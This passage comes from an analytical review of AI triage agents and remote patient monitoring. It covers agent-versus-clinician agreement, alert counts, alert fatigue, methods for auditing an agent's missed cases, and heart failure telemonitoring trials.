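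Each triage cost an average of $0.34 and took a median of 94.5 seconds. At 1,000 readings a day, fees for using the model come to about $124,000 a year, excluding the cost of development, maintenance and the staff who respond to alerts.

### Comparing the agent with individual clinicians

The clinicians often disagreed. Pairs of clinicians chose the same level for 59.7% of the readings they shared, and all three reviewers agreed on 42.8% of readings. One clinician classed 0.8% of readings as emergencies, while another classed 16% that way. The agent agreed with an individual clinician 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with each other.

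Kim and colleagues also compared the agent with each clinician by leaving out one reviewer at a time. For example, if Adams, Brown and Clark graded a reading, the researchers tested both Adams and the agent against the grade that Brown and Clark agreed on. If Brown and Clark disagreed, the researchers left the reading out of Adams's test. This is fairer than judging Adams against a majority that includes Adams, but it discards about 40% of the comparisons, probably the hardest ones.

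The agent matched the other two reviewers on 39 of 40 emergencies (97.5%), and the clinicians matched them on 24 of 40 (60%). For urgent and emergency readings together, the agent matched them on 90.9% and the clinicians on 69.5%.

Those 40 emergencies are the same 24 readings as before, with some counted more than once. A reading that all three reviewers called an emergency enters three of the tests, while one that only two called an emergency enters just the dissenter's. For the total to reach 40, 8 readings must have been unanimous and 16 split two to one. The agent's single miss is therefore the one already counted above. The standard is also uncertain, because one reviewer disagreed with the other two on two thirds of the "emergencies".

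One nurse practitioner accounts for much of the gap. This reviewer matched the others on only 1 of 8 emergencies but on 20 of 21 readings that were urgent or emergencies, so the reviewer must have labeled nearly all of the missed emergencies "urgent". Without this reviewer, the clinicians' figure for emergencies rises from 60% to 72%. According to the paper's abstract, the agent beat every clinician on both measures, but in the paper's own results the agent flagged 19 of the same 21 readings, one fewer than the nurse practitioner.

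Across all four levels, the agent matched the other two reviewers 75.5% of the time, compared with about 72% for the clinicians. It overtriaged slightly more often (18.9% against about 16%). The agent looks roughly as good as a typical reviewer overall and better at recognising emergencies, at least under these conditions. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries, and their median times per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. A nurse who knows the patient and can phone her might do considerably better.

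### The 17 severe disagreements

The agent chose a higher level than the majority in 105 cases. In 17 of these it was at least two levels higher, and two physicians graded those 17 readings again. One case is a convincing example of how reading the patient's record can help. An 87-year-old woman had left hospital the day before. Her weight, normally about 67 to 69 kg, had risen to 72 kg in roughly two days, and she had a history of swollen legs and breathlessness when lying flat. The majority had called the reading "not an issue", while the agent called it urgent. One of the two physicians agreed with the agent, and the other called it an emergency.

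The overall result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Working separately, one physician rated 7 of the 17 readings at or above the agent's level, and the other rated 11 that way. After discussion, they agreed that 11 warranted at least the agent's level and placed the other 6 between the majority's level and the agent's. Kim and colleagues count these 6 as support for the agent and report that none of the 17 was true overtriage. One could equally say that the physicians thought the agent's level was too high in those 6 cases.

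The physicians also saw the agent's full reasoning and the original votes before grading. A written argument for escalation, supported by facts from the record, is likely to sway a reader, especially when the opposing votes come without reasons. Hiding the argument would have made the test better. The researchers could also have included some of the 38 readings that the agent had rated lower than the majority. None of those were reviewed this way, so the review could show that some apparent overtriage was justified but couldn't reveal any additional undertriage.

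Two language models, including the one that runs the agent, then sorted all 105 cases by apparent cause. In about 15 cases, they linked the escalation to weeks without clinical contact, which the agent's instructions had said was not enough by itself to justify escalating. The cases the two physicians doubted were mostly normal readings, such as 121/75, that the agent had escalated because of earlier swings.

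AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and the six clinicians who set the standard co-wrote the paper. The readings came from one organisation on one day. Because the agent assessed each reading with no memory of its earlier assessments, the study can't show how early the agent would detect a decline or what it would do if the same patient sent another worrying reading the next morning.

### When to alert again

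Repeated alerts are a particular problem with continuous sensors. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, May 2026) tested an agent on 90.2 hours of recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) from 69 people, an average of a little under 80 minutes each. The recordings contained 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation. The system examined them in ten-second pieces and sent an alert only after three positive pieces in a row.

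The researchers compared simple rules about the spacing of heartbeats, a pretrained model that reads ECGs, both together, and both with a language model that judged urgency.

| Method | Episodes with a new alert (of 47) | Alerts outside any episode, per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heartbeat rules | 24 | 4.1 |
| ECG model | 12 | 0.2 |
| Both | 12 | 3.4 |
| Both, plus language model | 15 | 3.9 |

The system sent no new alert for 35 of the 47 episodes (74%), although the ECG model recognised 99.8% of the ten-second pieces that contained atrial fibrillation. Of those 35 episodes, 21 met the criteria for an alert, but a rule against repeating alerts blocked it. After an alert, the system kept the event open until it detected 20 seconds of clear recovery, and it sent nothing new in the meantime. The other 14 episodes never produced three confirmed pieces in a row, and 11 of them were shorter than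 30 seconds.

Whether the 21 silent episodes are failures depends on what the alerts are for. A person who doesn't know she has atrial fibrillation needs one alert, and a second an hour later adds little. A physician who wants to know how often it returns needs a record of every episode, but a log would be better for this than a series of alerts. Failing to send a second alert is more dangerous when the condition can get worse before anyone responds to the first. If a nurse hasn't yet answered an alert about Joan's weight and Joan becomes breathless at rest, the system should alert again.

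VitalAgent allowed for this by sending a new alert if the urgency rose. Only the language model could raise it, because the other methods always assigned low urgency. The language model could not cancel the detectors' alerts, so it could not reduce false alerts. It added about 39 false alerts while covering three more episodes, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it brought "no clear net benefit". Preventing a language model from cancelling a detector's alerts is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents the filtering that made Sentinel useful.

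### Judging urgency from a conversation

Sentinel and VitalAgent judged measurements, but an agent that telephones patients also has to judge what they say. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues tested this in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (August 2026). Their employer, Verily, makes an assistant that asks about symptoms and then recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. The researchers created 772 artificial patients, and a second program played them in conversations with the assistant. For each case, three to five physicians chose a level of care without seeing the assistant's answer. The most common choice became the standard, with ties going to the more urgent level.

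| Error | Cases | Rate (95% confidence interval) | Limit set in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Urgent case given less urgent advice | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6% to 9.8%) | 5% |
| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2% to 23.2%) | 15% |
| Advice more urgent than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0% to 14.7%) | 30% |

The assistant passed on a measure only if the whole confidence interval fell below the limit. It passed on overtriage and failed on both kinds of undertriage. It recommended self-care for only one urgent case and a non-urgent appointment for the other 27. Sentinel's errors were mostly overtriage, so language models are evidently not all overcautious or all undercautious. Their degree of caution may depend on the instructions, the model and the information available.

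These figures come from simulated patients with new complaints, not from people under long-term monitoring. Each had an organised medical history with an encounter in the past year, and the program that played them probably gave clearer answers than many sick people would. The assistant ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so a stronger model might do better.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported much worse results for OpenAI's consumer health service. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, usually a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses came from variations on four written cases, two about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33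 errors. In a further test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service fails when urgency depends on how an illness is developing. A monitoring agent's memory should help in such cases. But an agent that listens to families may also be swayed by them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when the message said relatives or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases changed 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Slightly more than half of all the changes were toward less urgent care.

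### Who decides what was urgent?

All these error rates depend on the standard the researchers chose. Kim and colleagues also scored Sentinel against the highest level any of the three reviewers had given. Its sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 80.0% and its specificity rose from 85.7% to 92.0%, although none of its labels had changed.

The effect of disagreement is even larger in the Verily study. When all the physicians agreed that a case was urgent, the assistant undertriaged 3 of 312 (1.0%). It undertriaged 25 of the other 94 urgent cases (27%). Unanimous cases are presumably easier, so the assistant may really do worse on the rest. But some of those 25 were counted as errors even though one or two qualified physicians gave the same advice as the assistant.

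The answer format also affects how often models appear to undertriage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the four emergency cases from the ChatGPT Health study to six other models. The models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original multiple-choice instructions. When they received the same facts in a patient's words, they undertriaged 50% of the time if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. Every free-text answer counted as a failure had recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as the 24 to 48 hour level. A patient who followed that advice would have seen a doctor sooner than that, though still perhaps too late for a severe asthma attack.

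This makes it hard to compare products by their published error rates. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage rates from 8% to 29%. The study with the lowest undertriage rate used a stricter definition limited to harm, so its tool wasn't necessarily safer.

Kim and colleagues argue that their standard probably makes the agent look worse than it is, since the agent gets no credit for noticing something that two hurried clinicians missed. The case of the 87-year-old woman supports them. However, the agent and the clinicians drew on largely the same records, so they could make the same mistakes. If a patient's real problem is missing from the notes, they may all wrongly judge her reading harmless, and the standard will count the agent as correct.

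Later events would be a more independent standard, although counting only admissions would class an alert as false when prompt care kept the patient out of hospital. One remedy is to run the agent for a few weeks without showing clinicians its labels, leave ordinary care unchanged, and then check which labels preceded an admission, an emergency visit or a change in treatment. Kim and colleagues call such follow-up of single readings impracticable in retrospect. But their study sent every reading that any reviewer had called urgent or an emergency to AnsibleHealth's clinical team, so the company may already have records of what happened to many of these patients.

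### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Because clinicians disagree about many cases, a cautious system might let the agent handle clear ones and send doubtful ones to a nurse. The agent would then need a reliable way to recognise doubtful cases, and asking it how confident it is doesn't seem to work. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, and in all 23 of the answers that undertriaged an emergency.

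Running the agent several times may be a better test of whether a reading needs a clinician. Sentinel changed its label at least once for 17 of the 100 readings it assessed five times, and a clinic could send such readings to a nurse. The five runs would cost about $1.60, or less if the clinic repeated only readings near the border between "monitor" and "urgent". Kim and colleagues did not check whether the agent and the clinicians disagreed on the same readings whose labels changed. If they did not, the extra runs would be wasted. Repetition would also miss mistakes that the agent makes every time.

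## How many alerts monitoring produces, and alert fatigue

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the agent had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 85.7%. About 22% of the readings needed a response within a day, and the agent's positive predictive value (PPV) was 64%. If only 2% had needed a response that soon, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of 11%.

Suppose 1,000 patients each send a clinic one reading a day, and 20 of each day's readings need a response. The agent flags 88.5% of those 20, or about 18, and 14.3% of the other 980, or about 140. Staff therefore receive about 158 alerts a day, of which about 18 are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of illness.

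| Readings that need a response | Correct alerts per day | False alerts per day | PPV | Missed per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 22% | 195 | 112 | 64% | 25 |
| 5% | 44 | 136 | 25% | 6 |
| 2% | 18 | 140 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 142 | 3% | under 1 |

As deterioration becomes rarer, correct alerts almost disappear, while false alerts become slightly more common because more of the readings come from people who are well. Better sensitivity would hardly help. At a deterioration rate of 2%, even if the agent detected every case, only 12.5% of its alerts would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 98%.

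The PPV of 11% may be too low, because specificity also depends on the patients. Kim and colleagues' counts imply that the agent flagged 43 of the 121 readings that clinicians wanted to review within two weeks, but only 9 of the 242 that they considered harmless. If almost all the other readings in a healthier group were harmless, the clinic would get about 36 false alerts a day instead of 140, and the PPV would be about a third. This estimate is based on only nine flagged readings, so a clinic would have to count its own false alerts before relying on it.

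### Alert counts in practice

*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) reports a year of alerts from a home blood pressure programme at a hospital in Rotterdam. The programme's 174 users sent 30,184 measurements, which triggered 17,293 alerts. The software handled 13,647 of these automatically, including 11,769 notices that a measurement was overdue. Nurses handled the remaining 3,646, or about 21 per user.

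The nurses reviewed each user's alerts for a day together, which reduced the 3,646 alerts to 2,101 tasks. In 77% of the tasks, they only closed the alert and updated the record. They changed treatment in 150 tasks, or one in 14. The study's estimate of 6.2 minutes of work per user per month averages over a full year, but the average user was active for only about seven months. Under the same assumptions (5 minutes for an administrative task and 10 for a clinical one), the work takes about 11 minutes per user per active month.

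Continuous sensors can produce far more alerts. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, followed 98 patients in Copenhagen who had just left hospital after an acute illness. About half had COPD. The patients wore a chest patch and an oxygen sensor on the wrist, and a cuff measured their blood pressure every hour. Applying simple limits to the recordings produced a median of 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty signals lowered it to 67, and requiring abnormal values to last for a set time lowered it to 5.

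Some implanted devices alert very rarely. HeartLogic, an algorithm in certain implanted defibrillators, tracks heart sounds, breathing, activity, night heart rate and the chest's electrical resistance, which falls as fluid builds up. Each day it combines these into a single index of how far they have worsened from the patient's own recent baseline. *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring* (Santini, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2020) reports on 104 Italian patients who had the algorithm activated. Over a median of 13 months, it raised 100 alerts, or 0.93 per patient per year.

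Clinicians judged 60 of those alerts meaningful, and 43 gave them new information and led them to act. The 40 alerts not judged meaningful amounted to 0.37 false alerts per patient per year, or about one for every 1,000 daily calculations. The scoring was generous because any alert that led to action for heart failure counted as meaningful. The research team also included staff of the device's manufacturer. In an earlier study that counted an alert as correct only if the patient was hospitalized for heart failure, the PPV was 11%. HeartLogic gave no warning before 5 of the 16 heart failure admissions in the Italian study.

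The next table converts these counts to a clinic with 1,000 patients. It includes the weekly AI telephone calls from the heart failure pilot described earlier. The Copenhagen figures are rough estimates, scaled up from the median patient's count.

| Programme | Alerts per day for 1,000 patients |
|---|---:|
| Copenhagen, simple limits | 74,000 |
| Copenhagen, after both filters | 5,000 |
| Rotterdam, all alerts | 480 |
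| Rotterdam, alerts handled by nurses | 100 |
| Weekly AI calls in heart failure | 66 |
| HeartLogic | 2.5 |

### Why the counts differ so much

Much of the difference comes from how often each system checks the patient. A sensor that produces a value every minute has 1,440 chances a day to cross a limit, while HeartLogic has one. The number of alerts also depends on where the limits are set. The Copenhagen system treated an oxygen level of 92% or below as abnormal, although many people with COPD usually have levels near that. HeartLogic compares each patient's readings with their own baseline and combines several sensors, so one odd signal is less likely to trigger an alert.

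The systems also count alerts differently. After removing faulty signals, the Copenhagen system repeated an alert every ten minutes for as long as the problem lasted, so three hours of low oxygen could produce 18 alerts. HeartLogic raises one alert and then stays in an alert state until the index falls well below the limit that triggered it. Patients spent 15% of their time in that state, or about 59 days per alert. If HeartLogic had repeated its alert every ten minutes, an episode of that length would have produced about 8,500 alerts.

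The number of alerts alone therefore doesn't prove how accurate a method is or how ill the patients are. To compare two products, a clinic would need to know how many separate episodes each one flags, how often it repeats an alert and how many deteriorations it misses. Averages also hide large differences between patients. In Rotterdam, 25 users accounted for 45% of the nurses' tasks.

### How alert fatigue develops in hospitals

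Alert fatigue affects the people who receive alerts, and it is a separate problem from patients tiring of questions. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, mostly about warnings in electronic records, such as possible drug interactions. The doctors said they sometimes no longer noticed an alert at all, and sometimes recognised its shape or title and dismissed it without reading the rest. Other alerts took so much effort to interpret that the doctors became frustrated, and some eventually dismissed those by habit too.

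The doctors complained about irrelevant alerts, repeated ones and several arriving together, but rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They paid less attention to alerts sent to a whole team, because each person could assume somebody else would respond. New doctors learned what to ignore by watching their colleagues click through warnings. Changing the colour or font helped only until doctors got used to it.

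Direct observation gives some support to these accounts. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital. Only 1% of alarms about patients' conditions on the general ward needed any action. The researchers estimated that nurses took 7.7 minutes to respond to an alarm if the same patient had set off fewer than 30 unimportant alarms in the previous two hours, 11.5 minutes after 30 to 79, and 15.6 minutes after 80 or more.

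Those estimates come from a statistical model, and the raw times are less consistent. On the ward, the median response was fastest in the group with the most alarms, at 8.3 minutes. But a quarter of the responses in that group took longer than 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes in the group with the fewest alarms. Alarm fatigue may therefore do harm mainly through occasional very long delays, which a median does not show. The study was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was, so workload could explain part of the pattern.

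*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 hospital studies that examined alerts. In some, staff ignored alarms or deliberately turned them off.

### Evidence from outside hospitals

Evidence from hospitals may not apply directly to home monitoring. A ward nurse can check an alarm by looking in on the patient, while a nurse monitoring patients remotely usually has to phone them. Home alerts also tend to wait in a queue instead of sounding in a corridor, so they are less disruptive but easier to put off.

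In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied alerts at clinic visits, mostly reminders about things like vaccines and tests. Among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

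The researchers tested whether alert fatigue came from clinicians getting used to an alert or from overload. If clinicians got used to an alert, they should have accepted new reminders less often over time, but acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline. The results fit overload better, because clinicians who got more reminders at once, and more repeats, accepted fewer. This suggests that a clinic should remove repeated alerts before it spends money on redesigning them. However, the study compared different clinicians, so it can't show that removing repeats would make any of them more responsive.

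Home monitoring staff report fatigue too, even with very few patients. *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* (Castonguay, Paré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 nurses and 11 managers in a heart failure programme where each nurse followed only one to five patients remotely. Nurses received alerts about weight, oxygen, missed tablets and lost connections. They found minor deviations and unfamiliar patients particularly tiring. One nurse who covered for colleagues admitted doing "the bare minimum" for patients she didn't know. The programme did not track how many alerts it sent or how quickly nurses answered, so the interviews can't show whether responses became slower.

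In *Barriers and Enablers to Routine Clinical Implementation*, Australian staff who monitor heart implants remotely complained that they could not adjust the alert settings in manufacturers' systems. They worried that the resulting workload would cause someone to miss a critical alert.

Clinicians may leave an alert unanswered for reasons other than fatigue. Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, examined 552 alerts about 162 patients in Philadelphia. The programme sent an alert only if at least three of the last ten readings were above target or one was very high. Clinicians acted on 343 alerts (62%), after an average of 3.2 days. They left treatment plans unchanged after the other 209 and recorded a reason for only 13 of those decisions.

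Two physicians then searched the records for reasons why clinicians hadn't acted on the remaining 196 alerts. They found one in 106 cases, such as a recent change in medication or a falling trend. The other 90 alerts, 16% of the total, had no apparent reason for inaction. Some of these may reflect fatigue, but a clinician could also have known something that wasn't in the record. *Remote Blood Pressure Monitoring With Social Support for Patients With Hypertension*, by the investigators who ran the trial that produced these alerts, suggests that the alerts may have overburdened primary care clinicians before a dedicated nursing team took over.

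### An experiment with different alert rules

*Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* comes closer to testing how alert rules affect decisions. Sixteen clinicians, mostly heart failure nurses, received simulated caseloads built from real home records. Eight saw alerts triggered by a weight gain of 2 kg in three days, four saw alerts based on weight trends, and four saw alerts based on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of electrical resistance across the chest.

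Clinicians with the simple rule spent an average of 149 minutes on their cases, compared with 80 minutes for the other two groups combined. They spent longer because the simple rule produced more alerts. Each alert took about half a minute in both arms. Clinicians who saw the simple alerts also rated those that preceded a real deterioration no more important than the rest. Fatigue could explain this, but so could the rule itself, since changes in weight over three days are a poor predictor of who will get worse.

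The chest measurement was the most sensitive method, but clinicians dismissed many of its correct alerts, perhaps because most of the clinicians had never used such data and the patients did not yet have clear symptoms. The researchers multiplied each method's sensitivity by the share of correct alerts that led clinicians to express raised or high concern.

| Alert rule | Deteriorations flagged | Deteriorations flagged and taken seriously |
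|---|---:|---:|
| 2 kg in three days | 13% | 6% |
| Weight trend | 33% | 25% |
| Chest resistance | 60% | 27% |

By this estimate, nearly doubling the sensitivity gained almost nothing. The numbers are uncertain because only four clinicians used each of the more advanced methods and nobody could phone a real patient. The multiplication is still very useful, because an alert helps only if the system raises it and somebody then takes it seriously.

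### What each remedy may hide

Duration filters ignore brief abnormalities. The Copenhagen filter required a shorter duration for more dangerous values. An oxygen level of 92% or below had to last an hour before it triggered an alert, compared with ten minutes for 88%, five minutes for 85% and one minute for 80%. This is reasonable because many short dips come from movement or a loose sensor. However, a patient whose oxygen falls to 90% for 50 minutes, recovers briefly and falls again might never trigger an alert.

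The filter's safety is unproven. Only three patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before those events, simple limits produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts, and the filtered system produced 0, 3 and 8. The unfiltered counts gave little warning, because all three were below the median of 74 for an ordinary day. Sigvardt and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the filter removed signs of real deterioration.

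Raising the limits is simpler, but it can also remove alerts that would have led to clinical action. Van Steenkiste and colleagues calculated that raising the limit for a single systolic reading from 170 to 180 mmHg would remove 54% of those alerts, and raising the diastolic limit from 105 to 110 mmHg would remove 47%. They describe the clinical implications as limited because the share of alerts that lead to clinical action would change by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

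That comparison doesn't show what the clinic would lose. If the new percentages refer to the alerts that remain, as seems likely, about a quarter of the alerts removed had led nurses to phone or message a patient or change treatment. Some of those patients would still have triggered another alert, for example after several high readings in a row, but the change would remove a good deal of useful contact as well as unneeded alerts.

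Grouping reduces repeated work without discarding any data. But a nurse who opens a group of ten alerts may overlook the one that matters, and grouping by time can delay the response to an urgent case. The Rotterdam nurses worked office hours, so they handled weekend alerts together on Monday. That may be fine for slightly high blood pressure, but it would be too slow for heart failure that worsens quickly.

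Automatic handling works best for routine events, such as a single late measurement. It becomes risky if the software keeps sending reminders to someone too ill to answer. The Rotterdam programme partly avoided this risk by handling single missed readings automatically and passing some longer gaps to nurses, who received 277 such alerts.

A programme's alert count can also fall because the patients with the most alerts leave. When the Rotterdam team reviewed the 25 users with the most alerts, it found changes to make for 13. Three needed different limits, three needed better instructions for measuring, and seven left the programme because they lacked the digital skills or couldn't keep to the schedule. Regular appointments may suit those seven better, but their alerts stopped because home monitoring had ended, so the lack of alerts doesn't show that they were well.

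Ranking alerts by urgency can miss patients, as filtering can, even though it keeps every case on the list. If staff have time for only 60 of 158 alerts, they will not get to the lowest 98. A patient with a slow decline could rank 70th every day and never get a call. Moving cases up the list the longer they wait would solve this, but it would sometimes put an old, mild case ahead of a newer, more serious one.

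An agent can also read alerts first and pass on only some of them. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, researchers switched on an AI filter for 445 people with implanted heart rhythm recorders. The number of alerts that clinicians had to review fell from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts, so more than 40% of the 1,752-alert reduction must have had another cause. The lower count also doesn't show that the suppressed alerts were unimportant.

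### Would an agent cure alert fatigue?

There are good reasons to think an agent would help. It can recognise that today's alert repeats yesterday's and check whether a physician has already changed the dose. In the Philadelphia study, clinicians often seemed to have left treatment alone for reasons like these. An agent can also summarise an unfamiliar patient's history, which might have helped the nurse in Quebec who was covering for colleagues.

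Fewer alerts can make up for lower sensitivity if nurses act on a larger share of them. In Kim and colleagues' study, fixed thresholds flagged 98.1% of the important readings, compared with the agent's 88.5%. If nurses act on 95% of the agent's correct alerts, they act on 84% of all important readings. Nurses using fixed thresholds would have to act on 86% of correct alerts to match that. If fatigue lowers their response rate below 86%, the agent leads to more treatment. Nobody has measured the two response rates side by side, but a gap of that size is quite plausible when thresholds produce nearly three times as many false alerts.

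The main objection is that the agent's misses are harder to see. A tired nurse who dismisses an alert leaves a record others can review, and the patient may trigger another alert the next day. If an agent decides that a reading is harmless, the nurse may never see it. At the 2% rate in the first table, the agent would miss about 2.3 readings a day, or roughly 840 a year.

Staff may also start to trust the agent too much. Newton and colleagues warn that clinicians could automatically accept accurate AI alerts, just as they now automatically reject inaccurate ones. This is a prediction, since the doctors they interviewed had not used such alerts. For example, if an agent attributes Joan's weight gain to fluid and the nurse agrees without asking Joan about it, her physician might raise her diuretic dose when the extra weight came from a heavy coat she wore on the scale.

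These dangers probably arise at different levels of accuracy. If an agent's PPV is 11%, staff will soon learn that most alerts are wrong, and the agent will cause much the same fatigue as a threshold rule. At 90%, checking each alert will start to feel like a waste of time, and the bigger risk is that staff will accept alerts uncritically. An agent therefore seems likely to reduce fatigue only if it is quite accurate, which is also when a clinic most needs a way to find the agent's mistakes.

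### Checking the cases an agent does not raise

A clinic can look for missed cases by having clinicians review a sample of the readings the agent did not raise. Purely random sampling is slow when misses are rare. In the example with 1,000 patients and a 2% rate, the agent leaves 842 readings unraised each day, and only about one in 370 needs a response. A nurse who read ten a day would take about a year to find ten misses. If she found none in the first 300, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, or about eight missed readings a day.

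A clinic can find the agent's misses more efficiently by searching where they are likely. In Kim and colleagues' study, fixed thresholds flagged all but two of the important readings, so they must have flagged at least 10 of the 12 that the agent missed. The readings that the thresholds flagged and the agent dismissed made up only a third to a half of all the readings the agent did not raise. A clinic could sample this group heavily and the rest lightly, then adjust for the different sampling rates.

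Suppose that over a month the agent raises no alert for 25,000 readings, 9,000 of which crossed a fixed threshold. Nurses review 300 of those 9,000 and 100 of the other 16,000, and find two misses in the first sample and none in the second. Because they reviewed one in 30 of the readings that crossed the threshold, they multiply the two misses by 30 to estimate 60 in total. If the agent also raised 530 correct alerts that month, its estimated sensitivity is 530 out of 590, or about 90%.

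With only two misses found, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 220, which puts sensitivity between 71% and 99%. The clinic would therefore need to continue for many months, but the work is modest, at about 13 readings a day compared with 158 alerts. The smaller sample can reveal problems that both the agent and the thresholds overlook, and it should include patients who sent no reading.

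Reviewers should not know what the agent decided, and mixing raised and unraised cases would help to hide it. The clinic can also measure uncritical acceptance by hiding the agent's label and reasoning on a random sample of the alerts it raised. If nurses agree with 95% of alerts when they see the reasoning but only 70% when they don't, the agent is influencing them. Some of that influence may be useful, because the agent may have found a fact that they missed. To distinguish useful influence from uncritical acceptance, a second clinician would have to examine the full record or phone the patient in the cases where seeing the agent's reasoning seems to change the decision.

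## Whether monitoring between visits improves patients' health

Earlier detection improves a patient's health only if the alert is correct, comes early enough to leave time for treatment, reaches someone who acts on it, and leads to a treatment that works. Joan's care could fail at any of these points. Her alert in week 3 was false. An alert on her last day at home would be correct but too late. One sent on a Friday evening might wait in a queue until Monday. If her kidneys no longer respond to a higher dose of her diuretic, a prompt phone call won't keep her out of hospital.

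Losses at each step multiply, so a programme can miss most preventable admissions even when no single step goes badly. Suppose 100 patients in a programme are heading for a hospital stay with heart failure. The system detects 60 of them, 42 in time. Staff act on 34 of those 42, and treatment works for half, so the programme prevents 17 admissions. Detecting 90 patients instead of 60 would prevent only about 8 more if the other rates stayed the same.

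### Two large trials that found no benefit

By 2010, a Cochrane review of the existing trials had concluded that remote monitoring for heart failure cut deaths by 44%, but many of those trials were small and their quality varied. *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reported a much larger trial, Tele-HF. Cardiology practices across the United States enrolled 1,653 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure within the previous 30 days. Half received usual care. The other half were supposed to phone an automated system every day and answer questions about their symptoms and weight on the keypad. Staff at each practice reviewed the answers on weekdays and had to contact any patient whose answers triggered an alert.

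The main outcome was death or readmission to hospital for any reason within 180 days. It occurred in 52.3% of the monitored patients and 51.5% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 percentage points in favour of monitoring to 5.6 points against it. The two groups had almost equal rates of death (11.1% and 11.4%) and of readmission for heart failure (27.5% and 27.0%).

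About 14% of the patients assigned to monitoring never phoned the system. Among the rest, the share who phoned at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in week 26, when fewer than half of all assigned patients were phoning that often. Chaudhry and colleagues think ordinary clinics would do no better, because the trial had chosen enthusiastic practices, paid them to take part and followed up with patients who stopped phoning.

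Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016) tried to fix these problems in the next large trial, BEAT-HF, reported in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*. They enrolled 1,437 people aged 50 or older who were in hospital with heart failure at six Californian medical centres. Before patients in the monitored group went home, a nurse taught them about the disease and showed them the equipment. At home, devices sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and answers to three symptom questions every day. Nurses at a call centre checked the data daily, phoned patients whose readings crossed a limit, and made nine scheduled coaching calls to each patient over six months.

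Within 180 days, 50.8% of the monitored patients and 49.2% of the others had been readmitted to hospital for any reason (adjusted hazard ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.20), so the trial provided no evidence that the programme reduced readmissions. Deaths did not differ significantly either, but the monitored group reported better quality of life at 180 days.

Both trials could have missed a modest benefit. In Tele-HF's usual-care group, 426 patients died or were readmitted to hospital, and 223 were readmitted for heart failure. Preventing 17% of those heart failure readmissions, as in the example above, would have lowered the 426 by at most 38, or 9%. Tele-HF was large enough to reliably detect a reduction of 15% or more, and BEAT-HF only one of 28% or more. But neither trial's results suggest fewer readmissions, so there is little evidence that they missed a benefit.

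### TIM-HF2 and its staffed centre

Koehler and colleagues (2018) reported a better result from Germany in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*. They randomly assigned 1,571 patients and analysed 1,538. All had been in hospital with heart failure during the previous year, and none had major depression.

Each day, the monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure and oxygen level, a recording of their heart rhythm, and a rating of how they felt. A blood test every three months helped sort them into low and high risk, and software put the high-risk patients first. Nurses interviewed every patient by phone once a month. Doctors at the telemedical centre in Berlin were available day and night and could change a prescription, arrange a home visit by a doctor or send the patient to hospital.

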